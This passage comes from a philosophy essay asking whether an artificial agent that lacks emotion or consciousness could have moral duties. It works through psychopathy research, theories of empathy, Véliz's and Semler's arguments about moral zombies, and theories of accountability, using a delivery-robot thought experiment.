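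In 1995, James Blair gave a version of the task to 10 psychopathic and 10 non-psychopathic inmates, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic inmates answered much as other adults do, but the psychopathic inmates treated the two kinds of act the same. Blair argued that most children find other people's distress unpleasant and so learn that hitting is bad whatever the teacher says, while children who will develop psychopathy do not learn this.

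But Blair's psychopathic inmates made the opposite mistake to the one this explanation predicts. Someone who feels nothing for victims should think hitting is fine if the teacher permits it. Neil Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the inmates tended to say *no* transgression was acceptable, whoever allowed it. They condemned talking in class as firmly as violence. Blair suspected they wanted to seem reformed, which is plausible, since a prisoner hoping for release has little to gain by telling a psychologist that some rules don't matter. Levy had written in 2007 that for psychopaths "all offences are merely conventional", which is nearly the reverse of what these inmates said.

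Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl repeated the experiment in 2012 with 109 inmates and tried to remove this incentive by making participants choose between the two categories, so that nobody could look good just by condemning everything severely. An inmate's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he told moral wrongs from conventional ones. Some narrower traits within psychopathy helped explain performance, as did IQ, so the result doesn't rule out every deficit. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

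The task might not measure moral understanding anyway. Nichols thinks it detects rules backed by strong feeling. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it, and they tended to treat this like a moral wrong even if the host had said it was fine. People who were easily disgusted were especially likely to do so. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009, 71% of participants thought the spitting had negatively affected the other guests. Disgust, which the researchers measured two weeks before asking about the spitting, no longer predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong without a rule against it. Believing that someone had been harmed did predict this. If Royzman and colleagues are right, Nichols's evidence for the role of emotion may instead be evidence that people can recognise harm.

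### Knowing and not caring

Other experiments use different tests, such as the dilemma in which pushing a heavy man off a footbridge would stop a train from killing five people. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of 23 studies that used these dilemmas or tests of moral reasoning, with 4,376 participants in total. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in unpublished ones.

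Even the figure of 0.14 may overstate the deficit. In the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the sign of a deficit, so a philosopher who carefully argued for pushing the man would also be counted as having one.

They found a somewhat stronger link in a separate analysis of what people consider morally relevant. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.26 with concern about harm, compared with −0.17 for fairness and −0.07 for loyalty to one's group. So people with more psychopathic traits tend to give harm less weight, much as the indifferent robot does, though psychopathy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in concern about harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* did find an effect on judgements about causing distress, and adds that standard dilemmas, which test abstract principles,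 may miss this problem.

Someone might also pass these tests by reporting other people's opinions, as a language model might repeat what philosophers have written. One study covered in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, tried to separate people's own moral judgments from their beliefs about society's. The researchers asked some participants whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy only misunderstood society's standards, they should have differed from everyone else by the same amount on both questions. The results suggested that they understood those standards somewhat differently and also had different standards of their own.

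The best-supported conclusion is that most people with psychopathy know roughly which acts are wrong but care less about it than other people do. Maaike Cima and colleagues proposed this in 2010 after finding that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people did. Even the claim that they care less needs some caution, because researchers have started to question whether people who score highly on Hare's checklist lack empathy at all. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* discusses a 2025 review of that question by Rasmus Larsen and colleagues.

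If this is right, Nichols's third premise is too strong. A defender could replace it with the claim that these people are not normally *motivated* by their moral judgements, and conclude that moral motivation depends on emotion. That would support Hume and would be a problem for moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate. We could use that conclusion to judge whether an agent without feelings is likely to comply with a duty not to harm, but we couldn't use it to establish whether the agent has that duty.

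### Is the reasoning normal?

Rationalists have mostly attacked the second premise. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that the practical reasoning of people with psychopathy is impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral deficits as well as sentimentalists can. Paul Litton makes a similar point about their capacity to govern themselves by reason. Hare's robber, for example, risked years in prison to avoid a short walk, which was foolish even if the attendant's injury didn't matter. People with psychopathy often fail to set realistic goals or stick to them, and may not consider the consequences of their actions. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also finds the evidence compatible with rationalism.

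This makes psychopathy a poor example of flawless reasoning without concern. But it doesn't yet explain why the robber was cruel. Many people who are bad with money, forget appointments and act on impulse are very kind. To explain the cruelty, a rationalist has to find a defect of reasoning that stops someone from treating other people's interests as reasons, and show that this defect isn't just a lack of concern.

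*Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy* (Coates, 2017) recommends a different defence, that emotion is part of how we respond to reasons of any kind. Coates draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the front of the brain. Some of them did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions about work and money. Damasio thought they had lost the gut feelings that warn most of us off a bad option before we work out what is wrong with it. On this view, a lack of feeling can be a defect in how someone responds to reasons, so Nichols was wrong to set reason against emotion.

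That account of people is attractive, but it doesn't show that every reasoner needs gut feelings. A chess program has another way to reject bad moves. The robot would need some way to notice that the injury matters and to let that determine what it does. Humans do much of this through emotion.

### Two kinds of empathy

Jeanette Kennett gave rationalists another argument in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). She argued that autistic people, like people with psychopathy, lack empathy, yet many of them are conscientious and care a great deal about doing the right thing. She concluded that a lack of empathy cannot explain why people with psychopathy are amoral. She thought they lacked "reverence for reason", a concern to find out what one has reason to do and to act on it, which these autistic people had. Her view seems much closer to Kant's than to Hume's. If she was right, a robot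 might learn to respect others in the same way, without sharing their feelings.

"Empathy" can mean either of two abilities. *Cognitive empathy* is the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, which a con man needs in order to deceive people. *Affective empathy* is the ability to respond to someone's feelings with a suitable feeling of one's own. Elisa Aaltola, whom Semler discusses, argues that autistic people tend to have difficulty with cognitive empathy, and people with psychopathy with affective empathy.

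Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, reviews experiments that support this distinction. In one, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice. When the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children. In another study, autistic adults had trouble identifying the emotions of people in photographs, but once the researchers told them the answers, their emotional reactions were about as strong as everyone else's. Bollard, borrowing a phrase from the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

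Kennett's example doesn't show that people can be moral agents without affective empathy, because autistic people seem largely to have it. Bollard argues that this empathy is a crucial part of their reverence for reason. But Aaltola's conclusion that moral agents need affective empathy doesn't follow either. In psychopathy, immoral behaviour often occurs alongside a lack of affective empathy, but also alongside recklessness and poor self-control. Semler adds that people with psychopathy may be bad moral agents, who understand moral concepts but choose not to act on them.

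Maibom argues in *Feeling for others*, using evidence from a group of clinical patients, that someone who can feel neither empathy nor sympathy may still be motivated not to harm others. This seems possible in ordinary life too. A tired nurse may feel nothing for a patient and still check his drip because he needs it.

### Wrongdoer or hazard

Suppose the petrol station attendant learns about the robber's diagnosis while recovering in hospital. She might still think he wronged her, or she might come to see him as more like a dangerous animal that somebody should have kept away from people. If he wronged her, he had a duty despite his lack of feeling, but he may have had none if he was only a hazard.

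In 2004, Cordelia Fine and Kennett argued, relying on Blair's work, that psychopathic offenders do not understand the difference between moral and conventional wrongs and so "cannot be considered to be moral agents". Later experiments have weakened that argument considerably.

In "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011), Gary Watson accepts that the cruelty of someone like the robber is really his own, and that we can judge him cruel for it. But he thinks that such a person cannot recognise other people's standing to make demands on him, so holding him accountable makes little sense. This implies that the robber had no duty if a duty is a demand that others can sensibly address to him. But if a duty is a strong moral reason against what he did, he could have had one without being accountable for breaching it.

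David Shoemaker argues that the emotional deficits of psychopaths leave them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they therefore lack criminal responsibility. The insensitivity matters here because, on the weak reading, an agent that cannot respond to moral reasons has no moral duties. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that the argument either changes the meaning of its terms or conflicts with the evidence. "Insensitive", for example, could mean that the robber was unable to see the attendant's injury as a reason against hitting her. Such an inability would release him from the duty, but experiments like Aharoni's give it little support. The word could also mean that he saw the reason but it didn't move him. That fits the experiments better, but it is also true of many ordinary wrongdoers.

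Others would hold him responsible. Levy lists several of their arguments, including Scanlon's view that we can blame people with psychopathy *because* their actions express a lack of moral concern. Nichols himself, writing with Manuel Vargas in 2007, pointed out that we blame people for breaking conventional rules, and asked why breaking such a rule wouldn't be enough to blame someone with psychopathy. Levy wants to excuse at least some people with psychopathy. But having an excuse is different from having had no duty, so one can agree with Levy and still think the robber breached a duty.

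The first verdict seems more plausible for the robber, who knew that the attendant would get hurt and could have gone home for his wallet. It would be less plausible for someone who was incapable of seeing another person's injury as a reason for anything. Such people may exist, but a diagnosis of psychopathy is not enough to identify them.

### A machine that never had emotions

The human evidence applies only partly to machines, because people with psychopathy still have some emotions. They get bored and angry, and they enjoy excitement, often excessively. No experiment has tested a person with no emotions at all, so we don't know whether such a person could tell moral rules from conventional ones.

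Psychopathy also combines a lack of concern with defects that a robot needn't share. If Maibom and Litton are right that poor practical reasoning explains much of psychopaths' immoral behaviour, a robot that plans carefully and keeps to its decisions might do better than the robber, despite feeling less. If Nichols is right, it might do worse. Human children may learn that hitting is wrong partly by reacting to tears, but a machine might reach the same judgement by learning from descriptions of injuries and from people's arguments about them.

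Semler imagines an agent with only cognitive empathy. It can work out that the bystander will be in pain, will miss work and would strongly prefer to avoid all this, and it can weigh these facts against the delay, but it doesn't share the bystander's distress. Semler thinks this is enough for moral agency, though she admits no such agent exists to test the claim. Since con men have cognitive empathy too, the agent must also be able to treat the bystander's pain as a reason. Semler argues that a desire for others to be well off could make this possible without any feeling. This desire would be a motive in Hume's sense, and it would appear as a high value of *w* in the scoring rule for the two routes.

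Kant thought that desire muddied moral knowledge. In *Could an AI follow the moral law?*, Whyman suggests that on Kant's view, an AI without senses or instincts might even be a *better* moral agent than we are. Whyman contrasts Kant with the philosopher Mary Midgley (1919–2018), who would have doubted that such an AI could reason in the relevant sense. In *Beast and Man* (1979), Midgley used studies of animal behaviour to argue that many species show forms of reasoning, and that human reason evolved to serve human purposes. Whyman concludes that on Midgley's view, other animals might be moral subjects, but we cannot conceive of an intelligence that isn't also an organism.

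The claim that intelligence in general requires feeling is hard to maintain now that machines prove theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Reason evolved to serve animal needs, but that doesn't show that it can't work without them. Feathers probably evolved before flight, perhaps for warmth, and they also work on arrows.

Midgley's view is stronger as a claim about *practical* reason. She thought that being rational involves having settled priorities as well as being clever. An animal that has to eat, rest and protect its young already has things that matter to it, some more than others, and deliberation helps it deal with conflicts among them. A robot with no needs could list every consequence of two routes and have no reason of its own to prefer either.

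The delivery robot does have priorities, since it weighs faster delivery against the risk of injuring people. Midgley could object that its makers chose them, but people don't choose their first values either. If the robot can question how much it values speed, notice that this conflicts with how much it values people's safety, and change its route as a result, it is doing much of what Midgley thought reason was for. It still wouldn't be hungry or tired, or have young to protect. Those needs help to explain why animals began to deliberate, but a robot doesn't have to share them to see that a broken leg would be bad for a bystander.

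## Whether a moral agent needs consciousness

A robot with no emotions might still have experiences. It might see the street much as a person does, or hear the bystander's footsteps, without feeling good or bad about either. Some philosophers think that a being with no experience at all could not have moral duties, however well it reasoned.

They mean *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with toothache. A state is *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning, memory and deciding what to do. If a robot's cameras detected the bystander but its route planner never received the information, nobody would expect it to take the bystander into account. Semler therefore agrees that moral agents need access consciousness. The dispute is about beings that have only access consciousness,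 such as a *philosophical zombie*, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does, even screaming and pulling its hand off a hot stove, but experiences nothing.

### The arguments for a consciousness requirement

Himma thinks that knowing right from wrong presupposes consciousness. He divides this knowledge into four abilities: using concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic moral principles, spotting the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it to clear cases. For example, a moral agent has to see that the rule against murder covers setting fire to a person. Himma also says that praise and censure suit only beings that can feel pride or shame. This is a reason to doubt that an unconscious robot could be blameworthy, but it doesn't explain why the robot would need experience to see that a rule applies.

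Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers an explanation. A moral zombie behaves just as human moral agents do, giving to charity or betraying its friends, but feels no pleasure, pain, guilt or compassion. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the decisions they make, and that neither can be moral agents. What she requires is *sentience*, which she defines as at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so a being that saw colours but never felt good or bad would fail her test. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

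1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To do that, it must understand what it means to hurt someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain can understand this.
4. It must also value things, such as other people's welfare.
5. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
6. Algorithms and moral zombies feel nothing.
7. So algorithms and moral zombies are not moral agents.

These are really two arguments, since the claims about understanding and the claims about valuing would each be enough for the conclusion.

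Véliz thinks we need to have felt some pain, though not every kind, to sympathise with others and want to help them. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pain is like. When we consider doing something that would injure a person, we remember being hurt ourselves, and we may flinch.

Some of her other examples are less helpful. She writes that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. This was a fair description of the programs that sorted job applications in 2021, though argument often changes what today's AI agents do. The 2021 programs lacked both reflective reasoning and feeling, so their failures don't show which of the two a moral agent needs. The moral zombie is a better test because it lacks only feeling.

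### Acting, and having moral concepts

Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz supervised, reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that an agent without phenomenal consciousness could have each of four capacities that moral agency seems to require.

The capacity to act requires beliefs, desires and intentions. In one of Semler's examples, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country. Having this belief doesn't feel like anything, and most of the time she isn't thinking about it. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but she need not feel any craving for it. Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, however, and John Searle held that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Kaitlyn's belief meets this condition, but a zombie's would not. Most theories instead define a belief by what it represents or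 does, and Semler points out that none of the most popular theories requires experience.

Moral agents also need moral concepts, including some concept of pain. Semler distinguishes the first-person concept, which we get from being in pain, from a third-person concept, which we use to think about other people's pain. An agent with only the third-person concept could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

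The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees because he thinks nobody can fully grasp the concept "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares an agent without them to a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from any object. She can sort objects by colour, but he thinks she cannot grasp why some colours are calming, since that depends on how they look. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and might work out that red suggests anger because it is the colour of blood and fire.

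This seems right about what it takes to have the concept. Still, the blind woman would presumably learn something if she could suddenly see, and a robot would presumably learn something from its first toothache. Whether the robot needs that knowledge to have a duty is a question about moral understanding.

### Responding to reasons without feeling them

Semler illustrates responsiveness to moral reasons with someone who is dividing money between two people and would divide it differently on learning that one had stolen from the other. She argues that an agent could respond in this way without conscious experience. Feelings help humans to notice moral problems quickly, but they also mislead us, and we sometimes have to act against them, as a referee does when he awards a penalty against the team he has supported since childhood.

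Véliz considers a moral zombie that steps off a woman's foot when she says it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. We could test this by varying the case. If the woman laughed and said she was joking, or if the zombie could only step off her foot by treading on a baby, it would do whatever a human would do. It is hard to see what the zombie is responding to if not her reason.

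Véliz also worries that machines follow proxies instead of moral reasons. A program that avoids making people cry will usually avoid hurting them, but it will also avoid vaccinating children. Programmers can add an exception for vaccines, but they can't foresee every case. This is a good objection to a machine that works from a list of rules. A machine that could work out why crying usually matters would not need the exception. Semler argues that such difficulties come from how people program machines rather than from a lack of consciousness.

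Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, defend a similar view of what it takes to act from principles of justice rather than merely in accordance with them. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted citizens to be committed to just principles and not to follow them only while it suited them. They argue that the opportunist's fault is that he would defect if the balance of power shifted, however warmly he feels about justice. A system without sentience could have a commitment that survived such changes. Researchers could also test a system's commitment better than a person's, for instance by putting the system in the majority in some votes and the minority in others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any present system has the required capacities.

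Reliably avoiding harm would not be enough to make a system a moral agent, since even a lift door reopens whenever an arm blocks it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require the system to understand moral principles and apply them to new cases, so their argument depends on whether a system without experience can understand anything about morality.

### Six tests of moral understanding

Semler takes her account of moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, who was her other supervisor. According to Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong has six abilities. In the two-route case, the robot would have to be able to do the following:

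1. *Follow another person's explanation.* A pedestrian tells the robot that a broken leg would mean weeks of pain and lost wages. The robot has to see how these facts support the conclusion that it should not take the short route, which is a matter of following an argument.
2. *Explain it in its own words.* The robot might only repeat phrases it has read, but so might a person who has been in plenty of pain.
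3. *Get from the reason to the conclusion.* The robot learns that the short route will break someone's leg and save four minutes, and concludes that taking it would be wrong. This is an inference.
4. *Do the same in a similar case.* This is the likeliest place for a hidden need for experience, because the robot has to judge which cases are similar. Suppose it could clear the pavement with a whine so high that only young people can hear it. Someone who has winced at a noise may see at once that this is another way of hurting people. But the robot's middle-aged designers can't hear the whine either, and they can find out that it hurts by watching teenagers cover their ears.
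5. *Get from the conclusion back to the reason.* If someone tells the robot that the short route is wrong, it has to answer that the bystander would get hurt, and not that the company forbids it.
6. *Do that in a similar case too.* The robot has to say that the whine is wrong because it distresses people, even if it also breaks a local rule about noise.

Semler concludes that none of these six abilities requires consciousness. This seems right, but all six involve using a reason, and part of the reason not to injure someone is that the injury will hurt. Véliz could say that a robot that has never felt pain can reason with the word "pain" but doesn't understand what pain is. The list therefore narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. Reasoning about pain doesn't seem to require experience, so if moral understanding does require it, that must be because experience is needed to grasp what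 pain is.

Some philosophers would reject Hills's list as too intellectual. Paulina Sliwa argues that people can understand that something is wrong without being able to explain why, and that emotional experience gives us a fuller view of what makes it wrong. But Sliwa allows that people can reach moral understanding in other ways, so Semler can accept that experience is one way to reach it.

### Whether some feeling has to come first

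Semler's best examples are about hardships that people haven't suffered themselves. In one, Mel has been sad, but this doesn't tell her what depression is like, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she said it did. Someone who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters that another person is one. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine how its suffering feels. In each case, people seem to rely more on what they know about the victim than on what they have felt.

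As Semler acknowledges, everyone in these examples has felt something. Véliz can say that Mel learned from her sadness that a state can be bad for whoever is in it, which a zombie could never learn. Once Mel knows that, she can learn the rest about depression from other people. Semler calls this minimal experience a "kernel". Examples about ordinary people can't show that a moral agent doesn't need the kernel, because all ordinary people have it.

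The kernel seems to matter most where explanations run out. Part of the reason the robot shouldn't break the bystander's leg is that it would hurt. If we ask what is bad about that, a person can think of what pain is like. A robot without experience could say that people in pain can't sleep or work, and that they beg for it to stop. But these facts seem to be evidence that pain is bad rather than what makes it bad. If so, the robot would know that pain is bad without fully understanding why.

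This may well limit what the robot could understand, but it doesn't follow that the robot would have no duty. A driver who can't tell red from green must still stop when the top light is on. The comparison is imperfect, because the law could have chosen another colour for "stop", whereas the badness of pain seems to depend on how it feels. But the example shows that a reason can apply to someone who has to detect it indirectly. On the weak reading, the robot has to be able to treat the bystander's injury as a reason against the short route, and knowing that the injury would be very bad for the bystander seems enough for that.

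There are also people who have never felt physical pain. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and has little or no experience of suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness. If only people who had felt pain could understand what it means to inflict it, we would have to doubt whether someone like her has a duty not to break people's legs, but nobody doubts that she does. Cameron has plenty of positive experiences, so Véliz could reply that feeling pleasure is enough for that understanding. But then people can understand pain without having felt it, and it is less clear why a robot couldn't learn about it from other evidence.

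Besides, the duty not to harm covers much more than pain. If the bystander were insensitive to pain, a broken leg would still keep them off work for weeks, and taking the short route would still be wrong. A robot with no grasp of pain could understand that. Even if the claim about pain were correct, the robot would still have a duty not to kill, disable or rob people.

Semler says that anyone who defends the kernel must explain both why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough to understand that causing it is wrong, and why having felt pain should help an agent understand the rest of morality. The thought that the robot wouldn't fully know why pain is bad is a start on the first explanation. The second looks harder, since it isn't obvious how having felt pain helps an agent see what is wrong with reading a friend's diary. Until someone supplies both explanations, the most plausible view is that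 experience deepens moral understanding and makes it more reliable, but that an agent could understand enough without it to have a duty.

That conclusion has to be tentative. Semler concedes that her case is partly speculative, since no such agent exists. She also doesn't claim to refute theories of responsibility that give emotions a central place, such as P. F. Strawson's and David Shoemaker's. Their supporters might even welcome her argument as showing that a theory of responsibility without emotions would count too many things as responsible agents.

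Thought experiments about zombies can't settle whether a moral agent needs consciousness. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. Véliz considers nearly the same creature and finds it incoherent as a moral agent. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that zombies show, at least conceptually, that moral reasoning and reflection don't presuppose experience, but allows that opponents may say a being has to be conscious for its acts to be truly its own. The paper adds that observation alone could not resolve this disagreement. The zombie's behaviour is stipulated, so people's conclusions depend mostly on whether they already think an apology without remorse can be real.

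### Whether a being that feels nothing can value anything

Véliz also argues that without feeling, an AI system's values would at most be "items on a list", perhaps with a number for how much each one weighs. This describes *w* well, the number of minutes the delivery robot would give up to spare someone an injury. If the engineers fixed *w* and the robot could never question it, it would be odd to say the robot valued the bystander's safety. But a reflective robot might raise *w* after learning how long a broken leg takes to heal, and defend the new figure to an owner who wanted faster deliveries. That looks much more like valuing something, although the robot still feels nothing.

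Chalmers supports this with imaginary beings he calls *philosophical Vulcans*, after the species in *Star Trek*. They are conscious and can see, think and act, but they feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A Vulcan might devote its life to science because it judged science to be important. Chalmers points out that we do many mundane things that bring us no pleasure. He also notes that neuroscientists distinguish a brain system for wanting from one for liking, and think that each can work without the other. He accepts that we could define caring to require feeling, but thinks that Vulcans would still value things in some sense.

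Declan Smithies holds that an action can't be justified without feeling. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds, though he doesn't want to hear the news or enjoy the music. Radioman seems to have no good reason to do this. Chalmers replies that Vulcans are different because they act on judgements about what is important. Smithies thinks such judgements can only pass on justification from somewhere else, but Chalmers points out that a similar argument would threaten our beliefs about mathematics. A robot that merely had an urge to steer round people would be like Radioman, but one that did so because they would otherwise get hurt would be more like a Vulcan.

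Vulcans are conscious, so they are a counterexample to Véliz's requirement but not to Himma's. Chalmers is inclined to think that things can be genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. But he says this to explain why a being's own life can go well or badly, and he is willing to grant for the sake of argument that zombies have desires that don't involve feeling. Such desires may be all the robot needs to be a moral agent. It has to give proper weight to the fact that the bystander's leg matters to the bystander, but nothing has to go well or badly for the robot itself.

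The argument about valuing has a problem because "value" can mean two things. If valuing something means having feelings about it, zombies can't value anything, but we would need a further argument that nobody can act for a moral reason without such feelings. If it means giving something weight for good reasons and standing by it, an agent without feelings might be able to value things.

### Duties without claims

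If Semler is right, and if only conscious beings can be wronged, an unconscious robot could wrong the bystander by taking the short route, but the bystander could not wrong the robot by kicking it to pieces. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler calls this difference a "moral status asymmetry". She concludes in her thesis that, if no other human interests were at stake, the robot would have to sacrifice itself to protect a person from even a minor violation of their rights. It could not object that this was too much to ask, because it would have no interests to weigh against the person's.

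It is not a contradiction for an agent to have duties without being owed any, though it sounds unfair. It would be a contradiction only if having duties required being owed some. We already accept that babies are owed duties without having any. According to Semler, most philosophers seem to assume that the reverse is impossible.

Kantians have a reason for this assumption. They think the rational capacities that make a being subject to duties also give it dignity, so a robot that had duties would be owed respect. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar result from Rawls. They argue that an AI system could have both a sense of justice and a conception of its own good without being sentient, and that it would then be a person who could make valid claims on us. A system with a sense of justice but no conception of its own good would not be a person by this standard, so their view may leave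 room for an agent with duties and no claims. These philosophers remove the asymmetry by giving the robot claims. The robot keeps its duties, so the bystander still has a complaint.

If morality is a bargain for mutual benefit, a being that nobody could help or harm would have no moral duties, because it would gain nothing from other people's restraint and so would have no reason to join the bargain. But this theory would also free a man from moral duties if he were so powerful that nobody could hurt him or do anything for him. Most of us would think it especially important for such a man not to injure people.

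The combination is therefore coherent, though unfamiliar. If the robot has no interests, nobody is being exploited. It is easy to picture it as a servant who secretly minds how people treat it, because every being we have met that has duties can also suffer. We might not be sure, though, that the robot has no interests. Chalmers would save one conscious human from a runaway trolley rather than five zombies. But he would save a whole planet of zombies rather than a chicken, because he isn't certain that the zombies don't matter. A similar doubt about the robot would be a reason to treat it carefully, but not to think that it is permitted to injure people.

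Semler also thinks that a moral agent that lacks consciousness could be unsuitable for some jobs. She sees no objection to an artificial mechanic deciding whether a customer with a sick cat should jump the queue. But she thinks it matters whether a human or a machine decides to send a soldier on a potentially fatal operation, partly because of the relationship between soldier and commander. An artificial commander could weigh everything relevant to the decision without being able to take full part in that relationship. This is a reason not to give it command, but if someone did, it could still wrong the soldier by risking her life needlessly.

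## Having a duty and answering for it

If an artificial commander needlessly sent a soldier to her death, her family would want someone to answer for it. They could blame the machine, but it might feel no shame, have no fear of prison and own nothing to pay them with. Himma would say that such a machine never had a duty to the soldier, because anything with duties must be open to blame. People can agree that the girl who punched her classmate did wrong without blaming her, but she will answer for her actions when she grows up, whereas a machine might never be able to answer for its own.

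### Resentment and demands

P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) is the usual starting point for people who think duty and accountability are inseparable. Someone who steps on my hand while trying to help me may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I will resent only the second person. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt *reactive attitudes*. They are responses to the good or ill will that people show, and they include a demand that people show one another some regard.

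If a man treads on my hand and I learn that he was pushed, I stop resenting him but still think he owes me consideration. If I learn that he is severely deranged, I may stop making demands on him at all. I then take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, and see him as someone to manage, treat or avoid. According to Open University notes on the essay, a person who warrants this attitude is not "seen as a morally responsible agent". Strawson adds that we do not see such a person as subject to the kind of demands we mean by moral obligation.

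Engineers usually take the objective attitude to a robot. When it injures someone, they look for the fault and retrain the robot. This does little to settle whether the robot has a duty, because people can take the same attitude to anyone for a while, as a nurse might with an abusive patient at the end of a long shift. Strawson's view implies that the robot has no duty only if the objective attitude is the only one that is ever appropriate to take toward it.

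Stephen Darwall ties duty to accountability more tightly in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on my foot. I could point out that my pain is bad, which gives anyone who can stop it a reason to do so. Or I could tell him to get off because it is my foot. That demand assumes that I have the authority to make it and that he can recognise this authority. Darwall thinks all moral obligation works this way. To owe something is to be answerable for it, and an act is wrong only if people could fairly blame the agent for doing it without an excuse. On his view, the robot owes the bystander nothing unless it can accept their demand as legitimate and hold itself to it.

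This excludes fewer machines than it might seem to. Suppose the bystander shouts that four minutes is no reason to break someone's leg. The robot stops, considers this, agrees and turns round, and later tells its owner why the parcel was late. The robot has done most of what a person does when answering a demand. Darwall might insist that it must also be capable of guilt, since guilt is how people accept that others' blame is fair. But he would then need to show that an agent has to *feel* this acceptance, which is close to what Véliz and Semler disagree about. So even if every duty involves accountability, a robot without feelings might still have duties.

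### Kinds of responsibility

Other philosophers think that "responsible" covers several different things. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Gary Watson considers someone who drinks too much and sleeps too little before an important performance. She has acted badly, and this reflects on her, but it may not be anyone else's business. Watson calls this kind of responsibility *attributability* and distinguishes it from *accountability*, which entitles other people to make demands and impose penalties. The difference is easy to miss in ordinary language because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes, citing Watson, we mostly talk of "holding responsible" when we are blaming someone.

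David Shoemaker adds *answerability*, which concerns an agent's judgement about reasons. It is fair to ask an answerable agent why it did one thing rather than another. A robot could be answerable without being accountable. If it took the short route, it might explain that it gave the injury too little weight and say how much weight it should have given. Yet nobody could properly be angry with the robot if anger is inappropriate towards something that cannot feel the force of that anger. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that people could hold a computer responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, as the fictional HAL 9000 does. His suggestion is most plausible if "responsible" means answerable.

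Given these distinctions, someone who says a robot "can't be responsible" may have ruled out only one kind of responsibility. But the distinctions don't prove that an agent can have a duty without being accountable. The performer's fault is attributable to her, but she may have had no duty to go to bed early.

A better argument for separating duty from accountability starts from the idea that we blame people for acts that were already wrong. We resent a driver who runs someone over because he did something he ought not to have done. If his act were wrong only because our resentment was fair, it would be hard to say what made the resentment fair. Darwall answers that the injury and the lack of any excuse make it fair. But both are also present when a reflective robot decides to break someone's leg, so Darwall still has to explain why removing the robot's capacity for guilt would turn its decision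 from a wrong into a mere misfortune.

Duty is easier to separate from punishment. Robert Sparrow and other critics argue that computers cannot be responsible because they cannot suffer, and so nobody can punish them. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, replies that a machine's responsibility would not depend on whether anyone could punish it. Suppose a man took a pill before a robbery that made him permanently indifferent to prison, fines and disapproval. No court could do anything to him that he minded, but he would still have a duty not to rob anyone.

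### Accountability without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to avoid disputes about minds altogether. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they define an agent by three features:

- *Interactivity:* it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- *Autonomy:* it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability:* it can change the rules by which its state changes.

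Whether something has these features depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. A pedestrian who watches the delivery robot for a month may see it learn, while a programmer reading its code sees one fixed procedure. The observer then uses the chosen features to define a moral threshold, which for the robot might be zero injuries. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. An agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility to be good or evil in this sense.

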